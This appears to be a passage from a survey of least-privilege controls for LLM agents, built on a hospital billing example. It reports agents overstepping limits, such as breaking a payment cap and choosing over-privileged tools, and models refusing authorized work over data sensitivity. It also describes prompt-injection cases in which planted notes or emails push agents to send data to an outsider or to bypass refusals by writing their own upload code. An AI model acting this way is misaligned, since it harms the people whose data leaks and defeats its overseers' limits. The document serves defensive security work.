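The experiment left out most of the controls that a well-configured company would use, so the 78% is not an estimate for such a company. All 90 runs used the same configuration, so the result cannot show which missing control mattered most. None of the ten models were from Anthropic or Google.

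Ma and colleagues then repaired the handoff by using ordinary code, rather than a model, to attach the employee's identity and list of permitted fields to each delegation and reject requests that lacked them. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted data leaked and every run counted as completing its task. The completion test was weak because an answer needed only one relevant keyword to pass. In one run, the new check rejected all three of the assistant's attempts to reach the specialist, and the assistant answered from the public directory instead. The repair also relied on instructing the specialist to return only the permitted fields, whereas it would be safer for the database to withhold the others.

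### Attenuation

The general rule for such handoffs, called attenuation, is that whoever passes on a token can remove permissions from it but cannot add any. The billing agent can read accounts and write the draft, so it may let the reviewing agent read only the draft. The reviewing agent cannot expand that permission to include opening accounts.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, use a function called HMAC that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The issuer computes a signature *s*₀ from a secret key. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "draft only", the holder computes

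*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on *c*₁ and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way. Removing *c*₁ would require *s*₀, which the recipient does not have. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and detect any tampering.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, enforce attenuation with a central table instead. Their program sits outside the language model and checks every tool call, message between agents, write to shared memory and new delegation. Each entry in the table records a grant. For the monthly report, two of the entries might be:

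| | Billing agent | Reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monthly report | Monthly report / review |
| Data labels | Approved accounts, draft | Draft |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Read, transmit |
| Destinations | Internal workspace, Alice | Internal workspace |
| Further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |

DelegateGuard creates a grant for the reviewing agent only if the grant's purpose falls within that of the parent grant, its labels, operations and destinations are subsets of the parent's, and its delegation count is lower. It then allows an action only if the right agent is acting, every part of the action fits the grant, and no grant above it in the chain has been revoked. If a patient's note leads the billing agent to request a reviewer that can send data to a charting service, the request fails because the billing agent's own grant does not include that destination.

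In the main test, Tran-Truong and colleagues placed malicious instructions in five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarising contracts. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. These attacks were easy to block because each asked for something that the grant plainly excluded, but the result confirms that the protection does not depend on the model resisting the attack.

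In a longer test, agents could converse and try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 45 runs without an attack still completed their tasks with it in place. The nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, which is meant to produce a public comment. The agent put the secret in a comment that it had permission to post.

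Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot close that gap if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. Such a monitor must treat a harmless message and a secret one the same way when the agent, purpose, operation, label and destination are the same. If it permits the harmless message to a destination that an outsider can read, it also permits the secret one. At the hospital, DelegateGuard could stop a manipulated agent from writing to Bob but not from adding unnecessary patient details to Alice's report. In a related test of 26 attacks, a program that inspected outgoing content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

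The result also depends on the first grant being correct. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard does not infer what the user meant, and it cannot control a tool that bypasses it to reach the network.

### Revocation through a chain of agents

A central table makes it practical to withdraw access from a whole chain. Suppose the manager cancels the report while the reviewing agent's job is still queued. Revoking the billing agent's grant in DelegateGuard also revokes every grant made from it, so the reviewing agent's first action fails. A fixed list of approved tools would let the agent proceed, because the tool is still on the list. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five such cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all five while the fixed list blocked none.

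Cascading revocation can also cut off access that is still needed. If two departments share one reviewing agent, cancelling one department's report should not stop the other's. DelegateGuard handles this if each department gives the reviewer a separate grant. VERA, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, represents delegations as a graph and keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains.

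A token that services can verify without consulting a central table is harder to revoke. Each service must either check a list of revoked tokens or accept the token until it expires. Short lifetimes limit how long a revoked token keeps working, but an agent on a long task must then renew its token repeatedly.

### Limits that several agents share

Attenuation keeps each agent within its parent's permissions, but it does not limit the total quantity that a group of agents can use. If the billing agent gives each of two helpers some of its 400 accounts, the helpers can still open only accounts among those 400. A limit on quantity, however, can be exceeded. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Neither has a larger allowance than its parent, yet together they can buy two.

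It does not help for each agent to check first how many purchases remain. Both could read "one" before either had bought anything, and both would then buy. The system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. If *R* is the quantity remaining and an agent asks for *n*, the step is:

*If n ≤ R, reduce R by n, record the reservation and allow the purchase. Otherwise refuse.*

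No other request can read or change *R* until the step finishes. If the first agent reserves the only item, the system refuses the second because *R* = 0. If the purchase definitely fails, the system can return the item to the allowance. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay in place until someone finds out what happened.

In another EAIR experiment, Ma and colleagues found that agents broke a shared limit even when they acted one at a time. Five customer-service agents dealt in turn with the same customer, who kept asking for compensation. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval. The staff handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap. Payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. In one run, the billing agent read that the customer had already received $40 and paid another $10. The next agent read that the total was $50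 and paid another $15.

These agents had seen the total and paid anyway, so better information would not be enough. The payment service has to store the limit and refuse any payment that would exceed it. Similarly, if the hospital wants Alice to receive one report a month and lets either agent send it, the mail service should keep one monthly allowance for both agents and reserve it before the first message goes out.

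## Working out which permissions a task needs

Attenuation and shared allowances keep agents within the permissions first granted, but someone still has to choose those permissions correctly. This is hard because a user normally gives an agent a goal without specifying the method, and different methods need different permissions. Users also rarely list what is off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent has to infer the limits from context.

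### Choosing a plan before choosing permissions

Suppose the billing agent has two ways to prepare an accurate monthly report for Alice. It can total the 400 approved accounts on the hospital's own machines, or it can upload all 50,000 accounts to a hosted analysis service that compares the 400 with the rest.

| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan | In the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 400 approved accounts | Needed | Needed | Yes |
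| Read the other 49,600 accounts | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Disclose account data to the analysis company | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Show the draft to the reviewing agent | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Send the reviewed report to Alice | Needed | Needed | Yes |

The hosted plan really does need all five permissions. Software that removes a plan's unused permissions would find nothing to remove, and an administrator who saw only this plan might conclude that the report requires access to every patient. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. For a goal *g*, let Π_*q*(*g*) be the set of plans that reach an acceptable quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

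π ∈ Π_*q*(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

The local plan meets this condition, but the hosted plan fails it on two permissions. If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare them by the access, disclosure and user effort each requires, and by running cost. If none qualifies, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a lesser result or ask the user to clarify. Which plans qualify depends on *q*. If Alice needed a comparison with the whole hospital, the local plan would no longer be good enough, and the hospital would have to decide whether the comparison justified the extra access.

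Agents do not reliably look for the plan that needs fewer permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of scenarios in which a less powerful tool is enough. Agents often chose a more powerful one anyway, especially after a temporary tool failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that 6 of the 11 agents tested chose a more powerful tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. A billing agent whose account query timed out might switch to a tool that exports the whole database.

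Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios. Showing each tool's privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to a more privileged tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agent still did not manage this in almost half of the scenarios, so the permissions it is granted have to limit it even when it plans badly.

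### Four ways to write the policy

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by hand | An administrator's knowledge of the work | Fixed permissions | Too strict for some tasks and too loose for others |
| Policy derived from trusted context | The user's request and facts that attackers cannot alter | Rules for one task | Blocks steps that nobody could foresee from the request |
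| Permissions fitted to a plan | The agent's list of intended tool calls | The smallest set of scopes that covers them | Accepts a bad plan, or misuse within a scope |
| Prediction of preferences | A person's past choices and those of similar people | Share or do not share | Shares data that the person would have withheld |

Hand-written rules can be very precise. In the framework that Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe, each application arranges its data as a tree, and a permission pairs part of the tree with an action. The hospital could write

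*Report(December)::ApprovedAccount(?), read*

where the question mark stands for any account on that month's list. AC4A enforces such permissions but does not say what they should be, and it trusts whoever grants them to choose correctly. Even a careful choice can reveal too much. An agent allowed to see only this week's calendar may learn about next week from an event marked "weekly".

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, measured how many fewer tasks an agent completes under fixed rules. They gave an agent 20 file and email tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each policy five times. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion reduced this to 12.2, and one that blocked every change reduced it to zero, because every task required writing something.

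The Conseca system uses a separate language model to write a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developers trust, which in the test included email addresses and file names but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, its output specifies whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary code then checks every action against these rules. If the task is to email Alice a monthly report, the policy might allow mail only to her listed address and forbid all deletion.

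With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, about as many as under the permissive fixed policy. Conseca was also better at blocking inappropriate actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test used a single planted message, so it is weak evidence of how well Conseca would stop determined attackers.

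Conseca tends to be too strict about steps that depend on data the policy writer cannot see. For example, the policy writer could not predict that the billing agent would need a payment history to explain an odd balance. Conseca's rules can also be too loose. A sample policy for answering urgent work emails lets the agent write to anyone at the company if the subject line contains "urgent". The agent writes the subject line itself, so this condition restricts very little.

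### Fitting permissions to a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan instead. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call does not always give the smallest total set of permissions. Suppose an agent needs to read balances and payment histories. Scope *a* allows three operations, including reading balances, and scope *b* allows three others, including reading payment histories. Scope *c* allows four operations, including both of those the agent needs. Choosing call by call gives *a* and *b*, which together allow six operations, although *c* alone would be enough and allows only four.

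MiniScope therefore solves for all the calls together. Let *x_v* be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not, and let cost(*v*) be the number of operations that *v* allows. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x_v*

under the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent does not yet have. The solver adds 1–6% to the running time.

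Its answer is optimal by construction, so Zhu and colleagues used it to grade other methods. They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their listed functions needed, and found six excessive requests. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed only functions for reading mail, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting mail. Those permissions allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

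The method cannot be more precise than the service's scopes, so a scope that covers all outgoing mail would still let the agent write to Bob. MiniScope also relies on a particular definition of "smallest". Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, 30–33% of the tasks had no single smallest grant. Google's finer scopes reduced the figure to 3.2%.

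One of Xu's Google examples is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough, and neither contains the other:

| | BigQuery permission | Cloud-wide "read-only" permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

MiniScope's cost rule would choose the first because it allows fewer operations. An organisation that worried more about unwanted changes might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing both to the person who approves the grant, since the choice depends on which risk matters more.

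### Predicting what a person would allow

The fourth method is meant to spare people repeated permission requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 people about which of their data a future assistant could share with various tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no once and have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers then combined a language model, which was given a person's earlier answers, with a system that found people who had answered similarly.

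The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on requests where its confidence was high, but those were only 25.9% of requests. Its false-grant rate was 15.2%, meaning it approved about 350 of the 2,319 requests that people had answered with "never".

Wu and colleagues calculated their headline accuracy using only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total, so the figure excludes people who wanted the assistant to ask again. Of the answers tested, 69% were "always". A program that approved everything would therefore have scored slightly higher than the system did for people with no recorded history (66.9%), but it would have overridden every "never". When the system had a person's answers to one to four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

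Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not produce least privilege, because people over-share. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The participants were also deciding about their own data. A system might learn from a billing manager's past choices what that manager tends to permit, but not what the hospital is allowed to do with a patient's records.

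### Evidence and authority

A prediction of this kind is evidence about a decision that someone else makes, and so is the text that the agent reads. The agent can look up Alice's address in the hospital's directory, but a request in a document to send Bob a copy cannot authorise the agent to send it.

Whether an agent may follow instructions in a text depends on what it has been permitted to do. The email that Tsai and Bagdasarian planted was only content when the user wanted mail sorted, but it became an instruction the agent could follow when the user asked it to carry out urgent requests. A hospital can also give this kind of permission in advance and limit it. It might let the agent take instructions from the billing manager's task list, but only about the report's layout and timing. That permission would not cover an item on the list asking the agent to send Bob a copy.

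Systems can lose this distinction when an agent summarises what it has read. A manager might write, "You may send this draft to Alice." If the agent shortens that to "draft approved for release" in its notes, a second agent working from them has no reason to withhold the draft from Bob. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

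Models do much better, though still imperfectly, when software tells them the source of each text and the permissions that apply. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that look identical without this information. A model passes only if it carries out the authorised request and refuses the other. Labelling the source of each text raised the pass rate from 6.2% to 49.6% on pairs where the source decided the answer. Stating the permitted scopes raised it from 4.9% to 51.8% on confused-deputy pairs. Most of the remaining failures were refusals of authorised requests. In 22% of failures, the model refused because the data was sensitive, without citing a missing permission. For example, a billing agent might refuse to open approved accounts because they contain health information.

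### Granting access in stages

The odd balance is hard for all of these methods because the agent can learn which permissions it needs only by looking. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorisation, in which the hospital first permits limited exploration. The agent then uses what it finds to look for a plan that works within its current permissions, and it must request any wider access separately.

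For the monthly report, the first stage might cover only the balances and dates in the 400 approved accounts. If the agent finds three balances that do not add up, it can stay within its grant by listing them as unexplained. If the hospital wants an explanation, the agent can request the payment histories of those three patients, for this report only. Someone can judge that request far more easily than an initial request for "payment history". The exploration has to be narrow too, because reading an account already discloses it.

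Granting access step by step could leave an agent with more permissions than planning the whole task at once, since an early grant may turn out to be unnecessary. Xu tested this on 23,448 synthetic workflows built from Google's permission tables. Choosing the narrowest option at each step produced the smallest overall grant in 98.8–99.5% of them. Xu did not run the test on Microsoft's tables, where there is less often a single smallest grant.

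Parkinson and colleagues add a way for permissions to shrink again. In their proposal, which they have not yet tested, an agent has a small baseline of authority and can borrow more within an outer limit that its owner sets. Each loan expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world in one session. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the price is multiplied by

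*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system does not allow a session to have all three. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent still has the data it read.

This rule would stop the billing agent from finishing its job as designed. Patient accounts contain sensitive data and notes that patients wrote, so an agent that has read them has two of the three properties and could not email Alice. Handing the email to a second agent would not help, because agents that receive delegated work inherit these properties. The hospital could remove the notes before the agent reads the accounts, or have a person send the report.

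### Should a language model write its own limits?

The best argument for letting a model write the policy is that no administrator can write a separate rule for every request staff might make. Tsai and Bagdasarian's results show how badly a single strict rule can fit varied work. A model can write a policy specific to each request in seconds, and users have fewer questions to answer.

But models make mistakes even when they have a complete plan. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the planned calls and the full list of scopes, and asked for the least privilege that would work. The three commercial models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly granted too much. Newer models do better on a simpler version of the problem. Xu asked six frontier models to choose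 from lists of grants that would all work, and in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions they chose one with no unnecessary permissions. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another grant on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

Better models may remove most such errors, but manipulation is harder to deal with. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that reads an email in which an attacker has written an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly works out the smallest permission the altered plan needs. The user then sees a request for permission to delete mail and can refuse it, whereas nothing would stop the deletion if the model could approve its own request.

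Some designs reduce this risk by having the model commit to limits on its permissions early. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, in which a coding agent predicts the permissions it will need before it sees any repository text or tool output. Ordinary software validates the prediction and turns it into an upper limit for the whole task, including any work the agent delegates. An attacker's text in the repository therefore arrives too late to influence the limit. But an early prediction will miss needs that only appear later, such as the payment histories.

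Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a classifier that estimates what the task needs with a ceiling for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. With this design, a model at the hospital could narrow the billing agent's access for each report, such as by leaving out payment histories in a month when every balance adds up. The hospital would set the ceiling at the 400 approved accounts and Alice's confirmed address, and only a person with authority over patient records could raise it. No policy the model wrote could then give the agent access to the other 49,600 accounts.

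## Blocking what an agent may not do

A limit of 400 approved accounts and one email address protects patients only if something blocks requests that exceed it. Suppose a patient's note misleads the billing agent into using its mail tool to try to send the finished report to Bob. The hospital can block this request at five points, and different information is available at each.

| Place | Information available | Does it stop the email to Bob? | What gets past it |
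|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The names of the tools the agent may call | No, because the agent needs the mail tool to reach Alice | Misuse of any tool on the list |
| Argument check | The tool's name and the values the agent supplied | Yes, if a rule limits the recipient | Programs that the agent writes and runs itself |
| Mail service's permissions | The agent's credential and the message | Only if the credential or the service limits recipients | Data that leaves through another service |
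| Sandbox | The files, programs and connections in the agent's environment | No, if the mail tool runs outside the sandbox | Anything a tool does outside |
| Network exit | The address that traffic is going to | No, because the traffic goes to the approved mail service | Misuse of an approved service |

After a refusal, the agent might write a short program that uploads the report to a website. That program never calls the mail tool, so the first three checks do not apply to it. The sandbox and the network exit have to block it instead.

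### Tool lists and argument checks

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and passes the model's requests to the tools. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Zuvic found that these three frameworks limit which tools an agent is offered but do not, by default, check the argument values of each call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) mentions this finding in one line.

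LangChain and LlamaIndex run whichever tool the model names, with the values the model supplies. They may first check the format of those values, which can catch a recipient that is not an email address but cannot catch a valid address for the wrong person. Stripe's toolkit, which lets agents handle payments, also has a list of permitted actions and uses keys with limited scope. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

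Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in a simulated shop, using a fixed output in place of a manipulated model. The output was a request to redirect the shop's income to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default path made the change. ScopeGate, a small program that checks each call against rules the operator wrote, blocked the same request. It blocks a call if no rule covers the tool, a restricted value is not on its approved list, an amount exceeds its ceiling, or the check itself fails with an error.

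ScopeGate blocked all 48 disguised or malformed calls in one test and allowed all 10 legitimate calls in another. The first test had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, as a payment amount. The old rule refused amounts greater than the payment ceiling, but "not a number" does not count as greater than anything, so it got through. The corrected rule accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

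The audit covers defaults in public code, so it doesn't show that agents in use lack argument checks. Developers can add their own checks or a human review step, and Stripe's hosted servers may apply checks that the public toolkit lacks. But a hospital that installed one of these frameworks without adding its own checks would have a tool list and no rule about Bob.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

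Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Two rules for the monthly report might be:

*Allow read_account when the account is on December's approved list.*

*Allow send_email when the recipient is Alice's confirmed address.*

Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The email to Bob matches neither rule above, so Progent blocks it. The agent receives an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

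A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, much as in Conseca, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The difference is that ordinary software classifies each change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

To test this, a program called an SMT solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. For example, a patient's note might lead the model to propose a rule that allows mail to Bob. The solver would find that call, and the rule would not take effect unless someone approved it.

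Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

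These headline figures do not test the approval step. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules. Three other results on AgentDojo are more informative about the design:

- With the first set of rules frozen for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
- With a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion, none did.
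- Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

One rival defence tested on AgentDojo asked a model to list the tools the task needed and removed the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it could only remove a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. The hospital would have to write rules for reading patient accounts too.

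Progent's approval step depends on the approver noticing a bad rule. For a report that is the same every month, the hospital can avoid this problem by writing the rules itself. Progent lets fixed rules take priority over the model's, so no model-written rule could override a fixed rule against sending mail to anyone but Alice.

Some harmful calls, such as emailing Alice before the second agent has reviewed the draft, pass a check on arguments because only their order is wrong. The checker in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) stores the plan as a graph and blocks any tool whose earlier steps are unfinished. If an argument's value is outside the plan's scope, the checker flags the call but does not block it. ToolFence, another system that Zhou and Zhang survey, checks where a sensitive value came from. For example, it could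 accept a recipient's address from the hospital's directory and reject one from a patient's note.

Like DelegateGuard, these checks cannot keep unnecessary patient details out of a message that the agent is allowed to send to Alice. Keeping them out requires some control over the data itself, such as labels that stay attached to it.

### AC4A's permissions on resources

A rule that restricts one tool doesn't restrict other routes to the same data. The hospital might limit *read_account* to the approved list and forget that the agent can also reach the accounts through a search tool, or through a browser in which staff view the billing system. AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman, attaches the permission to the data, so a single permission covers every route that the application has described.

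Each application supplies a function that lists the resources and actions a call requires. AC4A removes those the agent already has permission for and runs the call only if none remain. If the agent requests accounts 101, 102 and 103 but only the first two are approved, AC4A refuses the whole call. A dashboard shows the user which permissions were missing.

Before an agent sees a web page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent may not use, based on a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources and actions. In one demonstration, a user gave a browser agent permission to read the June 2026 calendar in Outlook. The agent could then see June's events, but July and the button for saving a new event stayed hidden. The same permission had the same effect on an agent that used the calendar's programming interface.

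Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations. One protected the history of a tic-tac-toe game, and the other involved booking a flight with a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A allowed and refused the right requests in both. They did not measure how often attacks succeed or how many tasks agents complete, so there is less evidence for AC4A than for Progent.

AC4A relies on the descriptions that applications supply. If a calendar's function lists only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, AC4A leaves visible anything that the configuration file does not mention, so a redesign of the billing page could expose patients' names until someone updates the file. Progent, by contrast, blocks whatever its rules leave out. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to maintain AC4A's descriptions its most significant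 practical limitation.

AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one event on a given date, the agent can also delete another event on that date. AC4A does not yet support permissions that depend on an amount, such as allowing only purchases under $200, which Progent's rules can express.

After refusing an action, AC4A can tell the agent to ask the user for the missing permission or to find a workaround. In its YOLO mode, a language model grants the missing permission automatically. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log of what the agent added. In the hospital example, it would let the agent mail Bob shortly after the initial refusal.

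### When a limit gets lost between systems

The mail service's own check fails if the user's instruction to "send this report to Alice" has been reduced to a token that grants only a general permission to send mail. The check would then allow delivery to Bob, which breaks the condition *E* ⊆ *P* that the user must have approved every effect the controls allow.

Testing the condition is harder than stating it, because the two sides use different terms. The policy refers to Alice and the report, while the mail service handles addresses and attachments. Zhou and Zhang add a mapping *α* that translates each technical effect into the policy's terms, so the condition becomes

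*α*(*E*) ⊆ *P*.

Under *α*, delivering a particular file to Bob's address becomes "the report goes to Bob", which is outside *P*. If Alice's address turned out to be a mailing list, *α* would have to count everyone on it as a recipient.

Software can check the condition automatically if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must use a form of logic simple enough for a program to decide. The mapping must include every resource a call might touch, even if it also includes some that the call doesn't touch. The sandbox must prevent the agent from bypassing the checks.

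Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should come with an effect contract, a description of what it may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A contract that leaves out an effect allows unauthorised actions, while one that lists effects the tool cannot produce blocks legitimate work. Contracts also go out of date. If a charting tool starts forwarding data to another company, its contract no longer describes what it sends, even though its name and arguments are the same. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, similarly warns that a tool running on someone else's servers can change at any time after approval, whereas an organisation can fix the version of a tool on its own machine.

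A recipient limit in the mail service is useful even if an argument check already enforces the same limit. A developer may connect a new mail tool and forget to write a rule for it, but its messages would still have to pass through the mail service.

### How often models resist injection

These checks matter partly because models do not reliably ignore instructions like the one in the patient's note. Models have become more resistant, though their measured resistance depends heavily on the test. Anthropic gives figures for Claude Opus 4.7, and the news aggregator TechFeed reports later figures from the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.

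| Model | Test | Attacks that succeed on one attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming, from the security company Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to earlier failures |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

The first row is not comparable with the other two. TechFeed reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan and two government institutes built the newer benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what the old one could measure. The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that model.

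Success rates also vary with how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed, which is the kind of attack the billing agent faces.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, it is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

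Cheaper models can be much easier to trick into attempting forbidden actions. In a benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, the attacker's text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. A hospital that chose a low-cost model for a routine monthly report would therefore depend more on its other checks.

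For the hospital, attack success rates after repeated attempts matter more than single-attempt rates, because an attacker needs only one success and can practise elsewhere on an agent that uses the same model. External checks help even when the model is already fairly resistant. Shi and colleagues found that 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% with Progent added.

### Sandboxes and credentials

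If the agent writes its own program to upload the report, rules about mail and account tools do not apply. A sandbox limits what that program can reach. Anthropic uses a different kind for each of three products:

- The Claude website runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot reach the user's computer, and its files last only for the session.
- Claude Code, an agent for programmers, works on the user's own machine. The operating system lets it read files and write in the project folder, but blocks network access by default.
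- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach only the folders that the user has shared, and the user can share a folder for reading only or without permission to delete.

The designs differ partly because their users have different skills. A programmer can often judge whether an unusual command is safe, but an office worker or a billing clerk may not be able to, so Cowork's boundary does not depend on the user's judgement.

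The hospital could run the billing agent's code in a container that holds only the 400 approved accounts. A program that searched every file there would find those accounts but no others, so the container would reduce the size of a possible leak without preventing one.

Credentials need separate treatment because a stolen password also works outside the sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the main computer's password store and gives the virtual machine only a limited token for the session, which Anthropic says can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. The agent cannot leak the credentials because they never enter its environment. It can still misuse whatever access the token allows, so this arrangement would not stop the email to Bob.

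A sandbox also covers only what runs inside it. Anthropic first ran Cowork's entire agent loop inside the virtual machine, but this made the product unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the tool servers that run on the user's computer, partly because some of them need to work with other local programs. Administrators now decide which of these servers to enable, as they would for any other software. If the hospital's mail tool runs this way, the sandbox cannot control what it sends. Isolation also prevents security teams' software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

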